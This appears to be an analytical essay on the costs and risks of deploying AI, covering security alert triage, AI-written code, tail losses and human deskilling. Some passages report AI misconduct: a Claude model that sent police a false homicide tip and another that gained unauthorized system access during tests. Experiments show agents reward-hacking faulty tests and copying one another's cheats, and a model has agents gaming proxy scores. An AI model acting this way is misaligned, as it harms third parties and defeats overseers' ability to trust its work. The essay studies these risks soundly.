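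An earlier mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much stronger effect. As *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes it, 27 radiologists read 40 cases, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

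The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias but also four that did not. Many of the nine had tested online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was weak or absent among experts doing something close to their own job. These findings are a good reason to distrust figures from online panels, but they don't explain away Bono's result, because the participants in that study were professional analysts whose pay depended on being right.

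According to *Trusting the Tool*, reviewers rely on AI less if they must decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations are less dependable because they can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. But deciding first means doing the whole task, which removes most of the time saving. A security team could do this for the alerts that matter most, but not for all 200,000.

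### What happens in live operations

Controlled trials assume that somebody would otherwise have looked at every item, but real security teams often can't. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana et al., 2025) cites an estimate that as many as 67 percent of security incidents go unresolved because there are too many of them. If the example team had time for only half of its alerts, chosen at random, it would overlook 50 intrusions and miss another 5 among the alerts it examined. An AI-assisted process that missed 14 would then reduce misses by 41 a year, whereas it would add four if the team read every alert. A buyer who assumes that analysts read everything may therefore reject a system that would make the organization much safer.

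Bono and colleagues also compared organizations that had adopted Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for analysts, with similar ones that had not. Three months after adoption, closed incidents were 68 percent less likely to be reopened. The estimate falls to 19 percent and is no longer statistically significant if the analysis includes organizations that reopened more than 80 percent of their incidents. The data are from 2024 and early 2025, and adopters may have differed from the others in ways that matching didn't capture.

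Even the larger figure is weak evidence about missed intrusions. Analysts reopen an incident when new information shows that they closed it too soon, so the measure counts only mistakes that somebody discovered. Reopenings would also fall if analysts trusted the AI's summaries and stopped rechecking closed incidents. None of the study's four measures counts intrusions that nobody found.

Microsoft's trial provides better evidence that AI can catch what people overlook. The phishing agent flagged all 11 malicious emails in the original set of 93. Analysts caught 79 percent of the malicious emails they saw when working alone and 88 percent with the agent's real verdicts.

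*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a more cautious arrangement in a working security center. An AI companion collected evidence from several systems and drafted the report, while the analyst made the decision. Experienced analysts could choose whether to use it. Keeping the decision with a person is sensible, but it protects less than it seems to if the analyst reads only what the AI collected, because an empty search result could then lead to both a wrong report and a wrong decision.

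### Flaws in AI-written code

A security flaw in software often goes undetected because the program works normally until somebody attacks it. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding that 45 percent of AI-written code samples failed security tests, and another that 12.1 percent of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub had at least one detectable weakness. Without comparable figures for human-written code, these findings don't show how much risk the AI introduced.

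*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares functions written by people with functions that AI coding models wrote from the same descriptions. The researchers ran automatic security scanners on both versions. Across 787,562 pairs, the AI code had more security findings, and more severe ones, in Python and Java. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand, the human code had more of the high-severity findings. Code from Claude Opus 4.8, a newer Anthropic model, had security findings on about a third of 600 further tasks, but the researchers had chosen tasks prone to such problems, so this is not its normal rate.

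Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, reached a nearly opposite result. They identified AI-written code from developers' own comments and matched it with older human code of similar size from the same project. A scanner raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were about equal, at 0.514 and 0.52. AI code had more high-risk alerts in C and fewer in Python and Java, the reverse of what Improta and colleagues found.

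The two studies' results most likely differ because Improta and colleagues scanned raw model output, while Mao and colleagues scanned code that developers had selected, edited and accepted. Developers who label their AI code may also be more careful than most. If this explanation is right, raw model output carries extra risk in some languages, and people remove much of that risk before the code reaches a project. A company that stops reviewing AI code can't assume that Mao and colleagues' result applies to it.

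Even if the risk per line is equal, writing more code increases the total risk. A team that writes 100,000 lines a year by hand would have about 52 high-risk alerts at the rates Mao and colleagues measured. If AI lets it write 300,000 lines, it would have about 154. Some of these alerts will be false, and scanners miss some flaws, but the total matters because an attacker can search all of the code.

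The same study found that AI-involved code needed little more repair than human code in its first week, but more changes within 30 and 90 days. A pilot that ended after a month would miss some of those extra changes.

### The false police tip and time to detection

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on what its Claude models had done on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. In one case, a model invented a tip about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia.

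- On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to make up and perform tasks on random web pages, submitted the tip through a police form.
- On September 28, Anthropic found the tip in its test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).
- On October 7, Anthropic told the Philadelphia police, who had known nothing about it, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports.

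Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that no one at either organization noticed the error for 72 days. The police learned of it nine days later and called the delay "unacceptable". Luckily, their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it wasted no detective's time. A believable tip could have sent investigators after the wrong person for more than two months.

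Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could search its logs, which the Veterans Affairs hospitals could not do with notes that chat tools had helped write. But a search can miss incidents if it leaves out some of the logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a January case in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to an outside system during a test. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed the case because it left out a set of relevant records, which staff identified only in August.

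Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial filter had selected. People would have needed 153,000 hours to read those at a minute each, so only a machine could have done the job. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity. This is only partly reassuring, because a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time.

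Time to detection matters because harm can build up for as long as an error lasts. The average number of undetected intrusions at any moment is

misses per year × average years until someone finds them

*CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. At that rate, the example team's 10 misses a year without AI mean an average of 6.6 intruders inside the network on any given day, and its 14 misses with AI mean 9.2. If the AI-assisted team could cut the time to 120 days, the average would fall to 4.6, lower than without AI. A buyer might therefore do better to spend some of the saved hours searching for intruders than rereading closed alerts. Searching helps less against an attacker who steals everything on the first day.

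A mistake discovered late also does more harm when the machine keeps repeating it. The alert system closes about 490 alerts a day, so a repeated mistake could affect some 35,000 of them in 72 days. If the team has recorded the reason for each closure, it can find the closures that share the fault and check those first.

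## Rare, large losses

With the AI system, the security team misses four more intrusions a year than its analysts missed alone. Their cost depends on how much damage each one does. Suppose a missed intrusion has one of three outcomes. All figures in this example are illustrative.

| Outcome of a missed intrusion | Chance | Cost | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 95% | $50,000 | $47,500 |
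| Serious | 4% | $1 million | $40,000 |
| Catastrophic | 1% | $100 million | $1,000,000 |

A miss costs $1,087,500 on average, so four extra misses a year cost an average of $4.35 million. The AI saves $1.7 million a year, which leaves the company $2.65 million a year worse off.

A manager who judged the purchase by its first ten years would probably call it a success. In 81 percent of years, all four extra misses are minor, cost a total of $200,000, and leave the program with an apparent gain of $1.5 million. In another 14 percent, one miss is serious and the program still seems to gain $550,000. The extra misses cause a catastrophe in only about one year in 25, so the company has a two-in-three chance of getting through a decade without one.

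Tail risk is the part of expected harm that comes from rare, very large losses. Here it makes up 92 percent of the average cost of a miss.

### Heavy tails

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but still common enough to matter. Many such distributions follow a power law for large losses:

chance that a loss exceeds x ≈ A × x^(−α)

A is a constant, and α, the tail index, sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) estimates a tail index of 2.7 to 2.9 for daily falls in the S&P 500, which tracks the shares of large American companies. At 2.7, a fall ten times as large is about 500 times as rare. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports a tail index between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses, from two studies published in 2019 and 2020. At 0.65, a loss ten times as large is only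 about 4.5 times as rare.

The second figure means that losses ten times as large are only 4.5 times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size adds about 2.2 times as much to the average as the step before. If losses have no maximum size, the average is infinite whenever the index is 1 or lower. A real company cannot lose an infinite amount, but its average past loss will jump each time a new record loss occurs, and a long quiet period is weak evidence about future losses.

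### The loss exceedance curve and expected shortfall

A loss exceedance curve gives, for each amount of money, the chance that a year's total losses will reach or exceed it. For the security team, the total includes all missed intrusions, 10 a year without the AI and 14 with it. Three points on each curve are:

| Annual loss of at least | Analysts alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 40% | 51% |
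| $100 million | 9.6% | 13.1% |
| $200 million | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The gap between the two curves is the risk that the AI introduces at each size of loss, and quoting a single point can hide it. Banks often report value at risk, the loss that they expect to exceed in only a small share of periods. The security team's loss exceeds about $101 million in one year in 100 without the AI and about $104 million with it. The AI seems to change almost nothing by this measure because one catastrophe determines the figure in both cases.

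Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst years, here the worst 1 percent. It rises from about $145 million to about $189 million because years with two catastrophes become twice as common. The increase matters to a company that could survive losing $150 million but not $190 million.

### What the data show about cyber losses

Recent cyber losses are lopsided in this way. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analyzes American cyber insurance claims from 2019 to October 2025, about 38,000 of which involved recorded losses. Half of those cost more than $83,000, a tenth more than $920,000, and one in 40 more than $5 million. Verizon withholds the average to stop people from quoting it, but says that it runs to seven figures, which makes it larger than nine out of ten claims.

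The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses publicly reported incidents from 2015 to 2024. The median loss was $603,000 and the average was $14 million. Five percent of incidents cost more than $32 million, and at companies with over $10 billion in revenue, five percent cost more than $266 million.

The two medians differ sevenfold, mostly because the sources record different incidents. Small breaches seldom become public, but insurers see many of them. Both sources probably understate the cost of the incidents they include. Cyentia often cannot capture indirect losses, and Verizon counts only losses that insurance policies cover, so Verizon describes its figures as minimums.

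The example's 1 percent chance of a $100 million loss overstates the risk for most companies. Carrier Management (2025) reports that eight claims in a collection by NetDiligence, a cyber risk firm, exceeded $100 million, or about one in 1,100 of the claims large enough to analyze. The share of large claims rises sharply with company size. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) found that 0.7 percent of claims from small and mid-sized companies reached $5 million, compared with 24 percent of claims from companies with at least $2 billion in revenue. If all eight claims above $100 million were among the 235 from these large companies, the rate there would be 3.4 percent. Even that would overstate the risk per missed intrusion, because intrusions that do no damage don't lead to claims.

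### How AI can change the tail

The calculations so far treat each extra miss as independent of the others, which is doubtful for an AI model. Analysts have similar training and procedures, so they share some blind spots, but they also differ from one another and from day to day. One AI model handles every alert, so it will tend to repeat an error, such as closing an alert because a search found nothing, whenever the same pattern appears.

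Correlated failures happen together because they share a cause. Suppose the AI system adds no misses in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth, attackers discover a pattern that the system always closes, and it adds 40. The average is still four extra misses a year, at a cost of $4.35 million. But the system now looks perfect in nine years out of ten, and the yearly chance that the extra misses cause two or more catastrophes rises from 0.06 to 0.6 percent.

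The same flaw can also affect every company that uses the product. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) argues that the largest possible cyber losses would come from events with more than one victim. It proposes that small and large events of this kind follow the same power law. If this hypothesis is correct, insurers could use minor events to estimate disasters they have never seen.

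Software supply-chain incidents, in which malware or a crippling bug enters widely used software, are a useful precedent. They account for only 2 percent of the claims in Verizon's data, but the costliest one in 40 of them exceeded $100 million, twenty times the equivalent threshold for claims in general. Sharing a supplier doesn't always lead to a large loss, though. According to an analysis by the insurance broker Willis (Insurance Journal, 2026), attacks through vendors made up 42 percent of ransomware notifications but only 5 percent of the costs. Willis also found that AI amplifies existing threats but does not yet appear as a separate cause of claims. The argument that AI makes very large losses more likely therefore rests on how the systems work, not on a record of losses.

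Broad permissions are another reason to expect larger losses. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined the 50 largest incidents that affected several organizations. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, and those 34 accounted for 99 percent of the recorded losses. An AI agent with valid credentials is in a similar position of trust. A 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that 74 percent of organizations gave agents more privileges than the agents needed, and only 22 percent applied their access controls consistently.

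An alert system that can only close alerts does harm when it dismisses a real intrusion. If the company also lets it disable accounts and disconnect servers, a mistake can halt the business with no attacker involved. Such interruptions appear in about 10 percent of the claims Verizon studied but make up 22 percent of known losses.

A fast agent can also do more damage before somebody stops it. If a colleague notices the mistake after an hour, an analyst who wrongly disables one account every ten minutes will have disabled six, while an agent that disables one every second will have disabled 3,600.

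### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that collaborate can also fail together by copying one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents, using six frontier models. The agents solved programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

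Working alone, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too. When the record contained only honest work, 4 percent cheated.

Rejecting the cheat was a weak remedy. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that saw them cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission and that the record gives them a working method. Both explanations may be right. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbors, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheaters after three rounds from 30 to 12 percent.

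These results matter to anyone who relies on several agents to check one another. If four agents each independently cheat 7 percent of the time, all four will cheat about once in 42,000 attempts. But if each agent that sees a teammate's accepted cheat then has a 94 percent chance of cheating, all four will end up cheating about one time in five, which testing a single agent alone would not reveal.

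Vaid's findings are good evidence against assuming that agents fail independently, but they don't measure how strongly the errors of the security team's own agents are linked. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Overlooking an intrusion is different from cheating, and honest mistakes may not spread the same way. A closer parallel would be an agent that closes alerts without searching the logs, has its closures accepted, and leaves them where other agents can read them.

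### When a better system raises the damage

A more capable AI system should make fewer mistakes, but each one may cost more. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI, D, and how much to spend on defending it, S. The firm's profit is

(θ + μ)D − D²/2 − [D / (D + S)] × λθD − S

Here θ is the AI's capability, μ is how ready the organization is to use it, and λ is how much damage a breach does under the firm's existing controls. The first two terms give the productivity gain minus the cost of reorganizing work. The fraction D / (D + S) is the chance of a breach, and λθD is the damage. Greater capability therefore raises both the gain and the damage.

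If λθ is greater than 1, the firm's best choice of security spending is D(√(λθ) − 1). Substituting this into the profit gives the best level of deployment:

D* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

A small increase in capability raises the first term, θ, at a rate of 1 and the security cost at a rate of √(λ/θ). When θ is smaller than λ, the security cost grows faster, so the firm should use less AI as it improves. Choi calls this the deployment paradox.

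Choi illustrates this by setting μ at 2 and basing λ on IBM's figures for the average cost of a breach in each industry. In health care, where λ is 2, the best level of deployment falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then rises to 1.34 at a capability of 4. In retail, where λ is 0.71, the best level rises throughout. The units are arbitrary, so only the direction of the changes is informative.

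The result depends on the assumption that more capable AI comes with more authority, meaning access to data, connections to other systems and the right to act. If a firm gives each system only the access its task requires, θ drops out of the damage term and the paradox disappears. Choi acknowledges that no dataset measures how much authority rises with capability. The model also assumes that attackers don't adapt and that AI doesn't help with defense. Adapting attackers could widen the range in which the paradox holds, while AI that strengthens defense would counteract the paradox.

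The security team could therefore replace its alert model with a better one without entering Choi's scenario, as long as the new model could still only close alerts. The danger comes when managers see how well it performs and let it disconnect servers as well.

### Who bears the loss

The alert example assumed that the company pays for every loss itself. Suppose instead that it is worth $20 million and would go bankrupt in a catastrophe, leaving customers, suppliers and lenders to absorb the other $80 million. Its own average cost per miss falls to $287,500, so the four extra misses cost it $1.15 million a year. Because the system saves $1.7 million a year, the owners gain $550,000 a year on average, while outsiders lose $3.2 million. Buying the system is therefore rational for the owners even if they estimate every risk correctly.

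Legal liability could return some of that cost to the company, but claims data suggest that it is a weak restraint. Liability to outsiders appears in only 6.4 percent of the claims in Verizon's data, with a median of about $22,000. Lawsuits take years, so the true share is probably higher. Some harm also spreads too widely for courts to trace. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes an attack on a carmaker that halted production and affected the whole British economy. The carmaker faces numerous class-action lawsuits, which are unlikely to cover everyone who lost business.

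Choi's model accounts for harm to outsiders by increasing the damage it assigns to each breach. In one example, a financial firm's breaches harm outsiders as much as they harm the firm. The firm chooses a deployment level of 1.84, while a regulator who could control only deployment would choose 0.26. Choi prefers policies that limit the damage, such as separating data and restricting access, because they let firms use more AI safely.

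A second model deals with losses that many firms cause together. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents value the firm's profit, but also a "proxy score", which they might raise by passing a test without solving the problem behind it. They divert some capacity to raising that score. The more they divert across the economy, X, the greater the chance, q, of a common event that destroys part of everyone's output:

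q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where ξ sets how fast the risk grows with X.

Market prices partly limit how much capacity the agents divert. When they divert more, firms have less useful AI work and want fewer employees, so wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then earns more profit, which draws the agents back to it. The common risk instead increases diversion, because it lowers the profit that agents can expect from useful work but doesn't change the proxy score. As they divert more, the risk rises again. With one set of numbers, the economy can settle with agents diverting either about 3 percent or about 87 percent of capacity.

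This feedback occurs only if the common loss reduces the proxy score proportionally less than it reduces profits. If both fell in the same proportion, the feedback would disappear, although diversion would still put other firms at risk. Pinter also assumes that owners can't directly control how agents use their capacity. In an extension, owners can pay for verification that makes agents less inclined to divert.

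Each investor in the model treats the common risk as given, since one firm barely affects it. Suppose 1,000 firms share equally in any common loss, which would total $10 billion. A firm can gain $20,000 by using agents that add 0.001 percentage points to the chance of that loss. This adds $100,000 to the expected loss of all firms together, but only $100 to the firm's own expected loss, so it goes ahead. If all 1,000 firms do the same, each gains $20,000 but its expected loss rises by $100,000.

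In Pinter's basic model, people are better off if all firms cut AI capacity slightly. That conclusion can reverse with two industries, because expanding AI in one can raise the price of the other's product and draw the second industry's agents back to useful work, so the model doesn't support cutting AI in general. To get a sense of scale, Pinter used language models to generate values for a hypothetical software industry. The central values implied a 0.10 to 1.33 percent chance of a common loss in a year, but values generated this way are very weak evidence.

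### Are tail estimates guesswork?

*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) points out that nobody can be sure that real losses come from a distribution with an infinite average. Analysts can keep the average finite by capping the largest possible loss, but the average then depends largely on the cap. With a tail index of 0.65, raising the cap from $100 million to $1 billion roughly doubles the average loss. Loss data also go out of date, and there are no records for kinds of AI failure that have not happened yet.

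However, a buyer who leaves out rare, large losses is also making an estimate, that their chance is zero. A rough range for that chance can be enough for a decision. The $1.7 million saving covers the four extra misses if they cost no more than $425,000 each on average. Minor and serious losses account for about $88,000 of that, so the purchase breaks even when the chance of a $100 million loss is about one in 300 per miss.

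NetDiligence's overall rate of one in 1,100 is below that threshold, and at that rate the team would gain about $1 million a year. Verizon's upper figures imply a tail index of about 0.8. Extrapolating to $100 million gives a chance of about one in 470, at which the team would still gain about $500,000. A very large company, for which one in 100 is plausible, would lose money. Most mid-sized companies could therefore decide with a crude estimate, but guesswork is a serious problem for companies whose plausible range includes one in 300.

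### Can AI shrink the tail?

AI may also make catastrophes rarer by finding intruders sooner or containing them faster. Allianz's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) says that detection and response can cut the cost of a claim by a factor of 1,000. This is an insurer's best-case figure, and it covers security measures in general, not AI alone. Very large losses can shrink over time. Cyentia found that the threshold for the costliest tenth of system intrusions fell from $221 million in 2008 to $7.4 million in 2024, even as the median loss doubled.

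Suppose the AI system still misses 14 intrusions a year instead of 10 but helps the team contain them, which cuts the chance that a miss becomes catastrophic from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The average annual loss falls from $10.9 million to $8.2 million, and the expected shortfall from about $145 million to about $125 million. The AI then reduces risk despite the extra misses, and the company keeps the labor savings. A cut to about 0.7 percent would be enough to offset the four extra misses.

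Much of the risk depends on how the AI contains an intruder. If it alerts a person who then disconnects the server, the company gains time without giving the AI new powers. If it disconnects servers itself, it can stop an attack within seconds, but a false alarm can shut down the business just as quickly.

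## Loss of human skill

Stopping an attack by hand, or getting a business running again after a false alarm, takes people who still know how to do the work. They also need this skill to review what an AI system produces, take over when it fails, and train their successors. Most of them keep up the skill by doing the work, so an hour saved is often an hour of practice lost. A count of hours saved leaves out this loss, so a company can report savings for years while its employees become less skilled.

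Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes the same gap in much larger records. Anthropic's index of AI use covers more than four million conversations but does not record whether the users could have done the work alone. Output and ability can move in opposite directions. Fan cites data from a learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions. After ChatGPT came out, students there spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of what they remembered.

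### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task without AI through disuse. Someone who has used AI since their first day on the job may never have developed that ability, which Ke and colleagues, writing about medical education, call "never-skilling". General experience doesn't prevent this, since a veteran engineer is a beginner with an unfamiliar programming tool.

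Whether workers lose a skill or never learn it affects what a company will notice. Suppose each of a team's 20 experts mishandles 10 percent of cases when working without AI. Two retire every year, and their replacements, who have always had AI, would mishandle 40 percent without it. After five years the team's average is 25 percent, although nobody has become worse at the job. Testing the same people over time would not reveal the problem. The remedies also differ, because an expert who is out of practice may need only a refresher, while a person who never learned needs to be taught, and the experts who could teach them are retiring.

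Economists have begun to model how automating entry-level work removes the tasks juniors learn from, and Catalini and colleagues predicted that this would make people able to check AI's work scarce. Early studies that Fan cites found that firms adopting AI hired fewer junior staff. These hiring figures support only part of the prediction, because they don't measure how much juniors learn. But firms do have an incentive to train fewer juniors, since a firm that trains one pays the full cost and a competitor may then hire that person.

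### Immediate, habituation and skilling effects

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines these changes exactly. In a simplified version of its notation, Y(past, now) is the average quality of people's decisions at a given time. "Past" is 1 if they had AI for all their earlier decisions and 0 if they never had it. "Now" is 1 if they have AI for the present decision and 0 if they don't.

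- Immediate effect: δ = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0). This is what happens when people get AI for the first time.
- Habituation effect: Δ = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1). This is the difference between regular users and first-time users when both have AI.
- Skilling effect: λ = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0). This is the difference between people who have just lost AI and people who never had it.

A negative skilling effect indicates deskilling, and a positive one means that people learned from working with AI. Wang and Baiocchi also define the global effect, τ = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), which equals δ + Δ. Suppose that, after a year, four groups of doctors each judge 100 cases.

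| AI until now | AI for these cases | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 80 |
| No | Yes | 88 |
| Yes | Yes | 85 |
| Yes | No | 74 |

The immediate effect is +8, the habituation effect is −3, and the global effect is +5, so AI still helps these doctors, but less than it did on the first day. The skilling effect is −6, so they are worse off than before if the AI breaks down.

If the hospital never measured its doctors before it bought the system, it can compare only the last two rows. It would find a gain of 11 instead of the real gain of 5, because the doctors' unaided work has worsened.

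Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of AI assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behavior under repeated use. They propose a trial in which some people always have AI, some never do, and others either gain or lose it at staggered times. This design needs more participants than a simple comparison because fewer contribute to the estimate of the overall effect. Their definitions assume a fixed system that gives one recommendation per decision, so they would need to be adapted for chatbots.

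### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known field evidence of deskilling comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centers that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during camera examinations of the bowel. It measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The system ran on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

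The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the system arrived to 22.4 percent of 648 afterward, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the months after the system arrived, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI. This was 2.9 points above their unaided rate in the same period and 3.1 points below their rate before AI, though the 3.1-point difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the drop in unaided detection is real, trials that use such doctors as the comparison group exaggerate the benefit of AI.

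There are good reasons to doubt that the whole drop is deskilling:

- Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the patients may have differed and the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking.
- The largest drops came where detection had been highest. One center started at 39.7 percent and lost 12.1 points. Five of the 19 doctors, who had started at 37.5 percent, account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Unusually high rates tend to come down by themselves.
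- The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note that critics find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

The last objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, in line with the main result, and advanced adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to detect a modest change. The objection still suggests that any harm to patients was smaller than the 6-point drop implies.

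*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
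|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain with AI was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. This is reassuring but does not rule out a loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial had no group that never used AI. The trainees' phases lasted about two years in total, and they would probably have improved over that time anyway, which could have hidden some deskilling.

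Both results may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps people pay less attention while they are used to having help, and recover when they know it has gone. In that case, the Polish result reflects reliance more than lost ability. The effect would still matter if a hospital's system failed without warning.

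A three-year Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), put AI in half of one center's examination rooms. Pedersen and colleagues report that unaided detection did not decline, but add that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

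Any loss of skill also has to be weighed against what AI adds. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that AI raised detection among doctors at every skill level in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US Veterans Health Administration facilities. A clinic can therefore gain from AI overall even if some of its doctors become less skilled at working without it.

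### Learning with AI

The evidence on people who are still learning comes from experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Half of the participants could use an AI assistant that would write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

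The AI group scored 50 percent on average and the group without AI scored 67 percent, according to *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, a summary of the experiment. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns among the AI users.

| How participants used AI | Average time (min) | Quiz score |
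|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then worked to understand it | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 22 | 65% |
| Delegated the tasks to AI | 19.5 | 39% |
| Relied on AI more and more | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI do the debugging | 31 | 24% |

A manager who measured only time would rank delegation first. People who took the time to understand the AI's code needed four and a half minutes longer but scored more than twice as high. However, only 26 AI users were spread across the six patterns, and they chose how to use the AI, so the better scorers may have been better or more motivated programmers. The 17-point difference between the two randomized groups is stronger evidence. The assistant, GPT-4o, is old, and a current one would probably save more time, but it would not obviously help people learn more.

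Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people keep trying once AI is gone, in three online experiments with 1,222 people. Participants worked through a series of problems, and some of them used an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, and the researchers counted skipping as giving up.

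| Final problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues' first experiment overstates the effect. It excluded people who could not do basic fractions, but weak participants in the AI group could pass the screening by copying the assistant's answers. The second experiment screened everyone before the AI was available. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in how often people skipped problems was no longer significant. Most of the remaining harm was among the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked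 for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI.

These results reflect effort rather than lost ability, because people do not forget fractions in fifteen minutes. The participants' pay did not depend on their answers, and the researchers did not test them again later. Effort still matters to employers, because a person who takes over from a failed system has to be willing to work through a hard problem unaided.

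The longer experiments that Fan reviews had mixed results. Among 120 students, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In another trial, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. Participants who used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most. Fan concludes that outcomes seem to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, though no experiment has yet randomized that directly.

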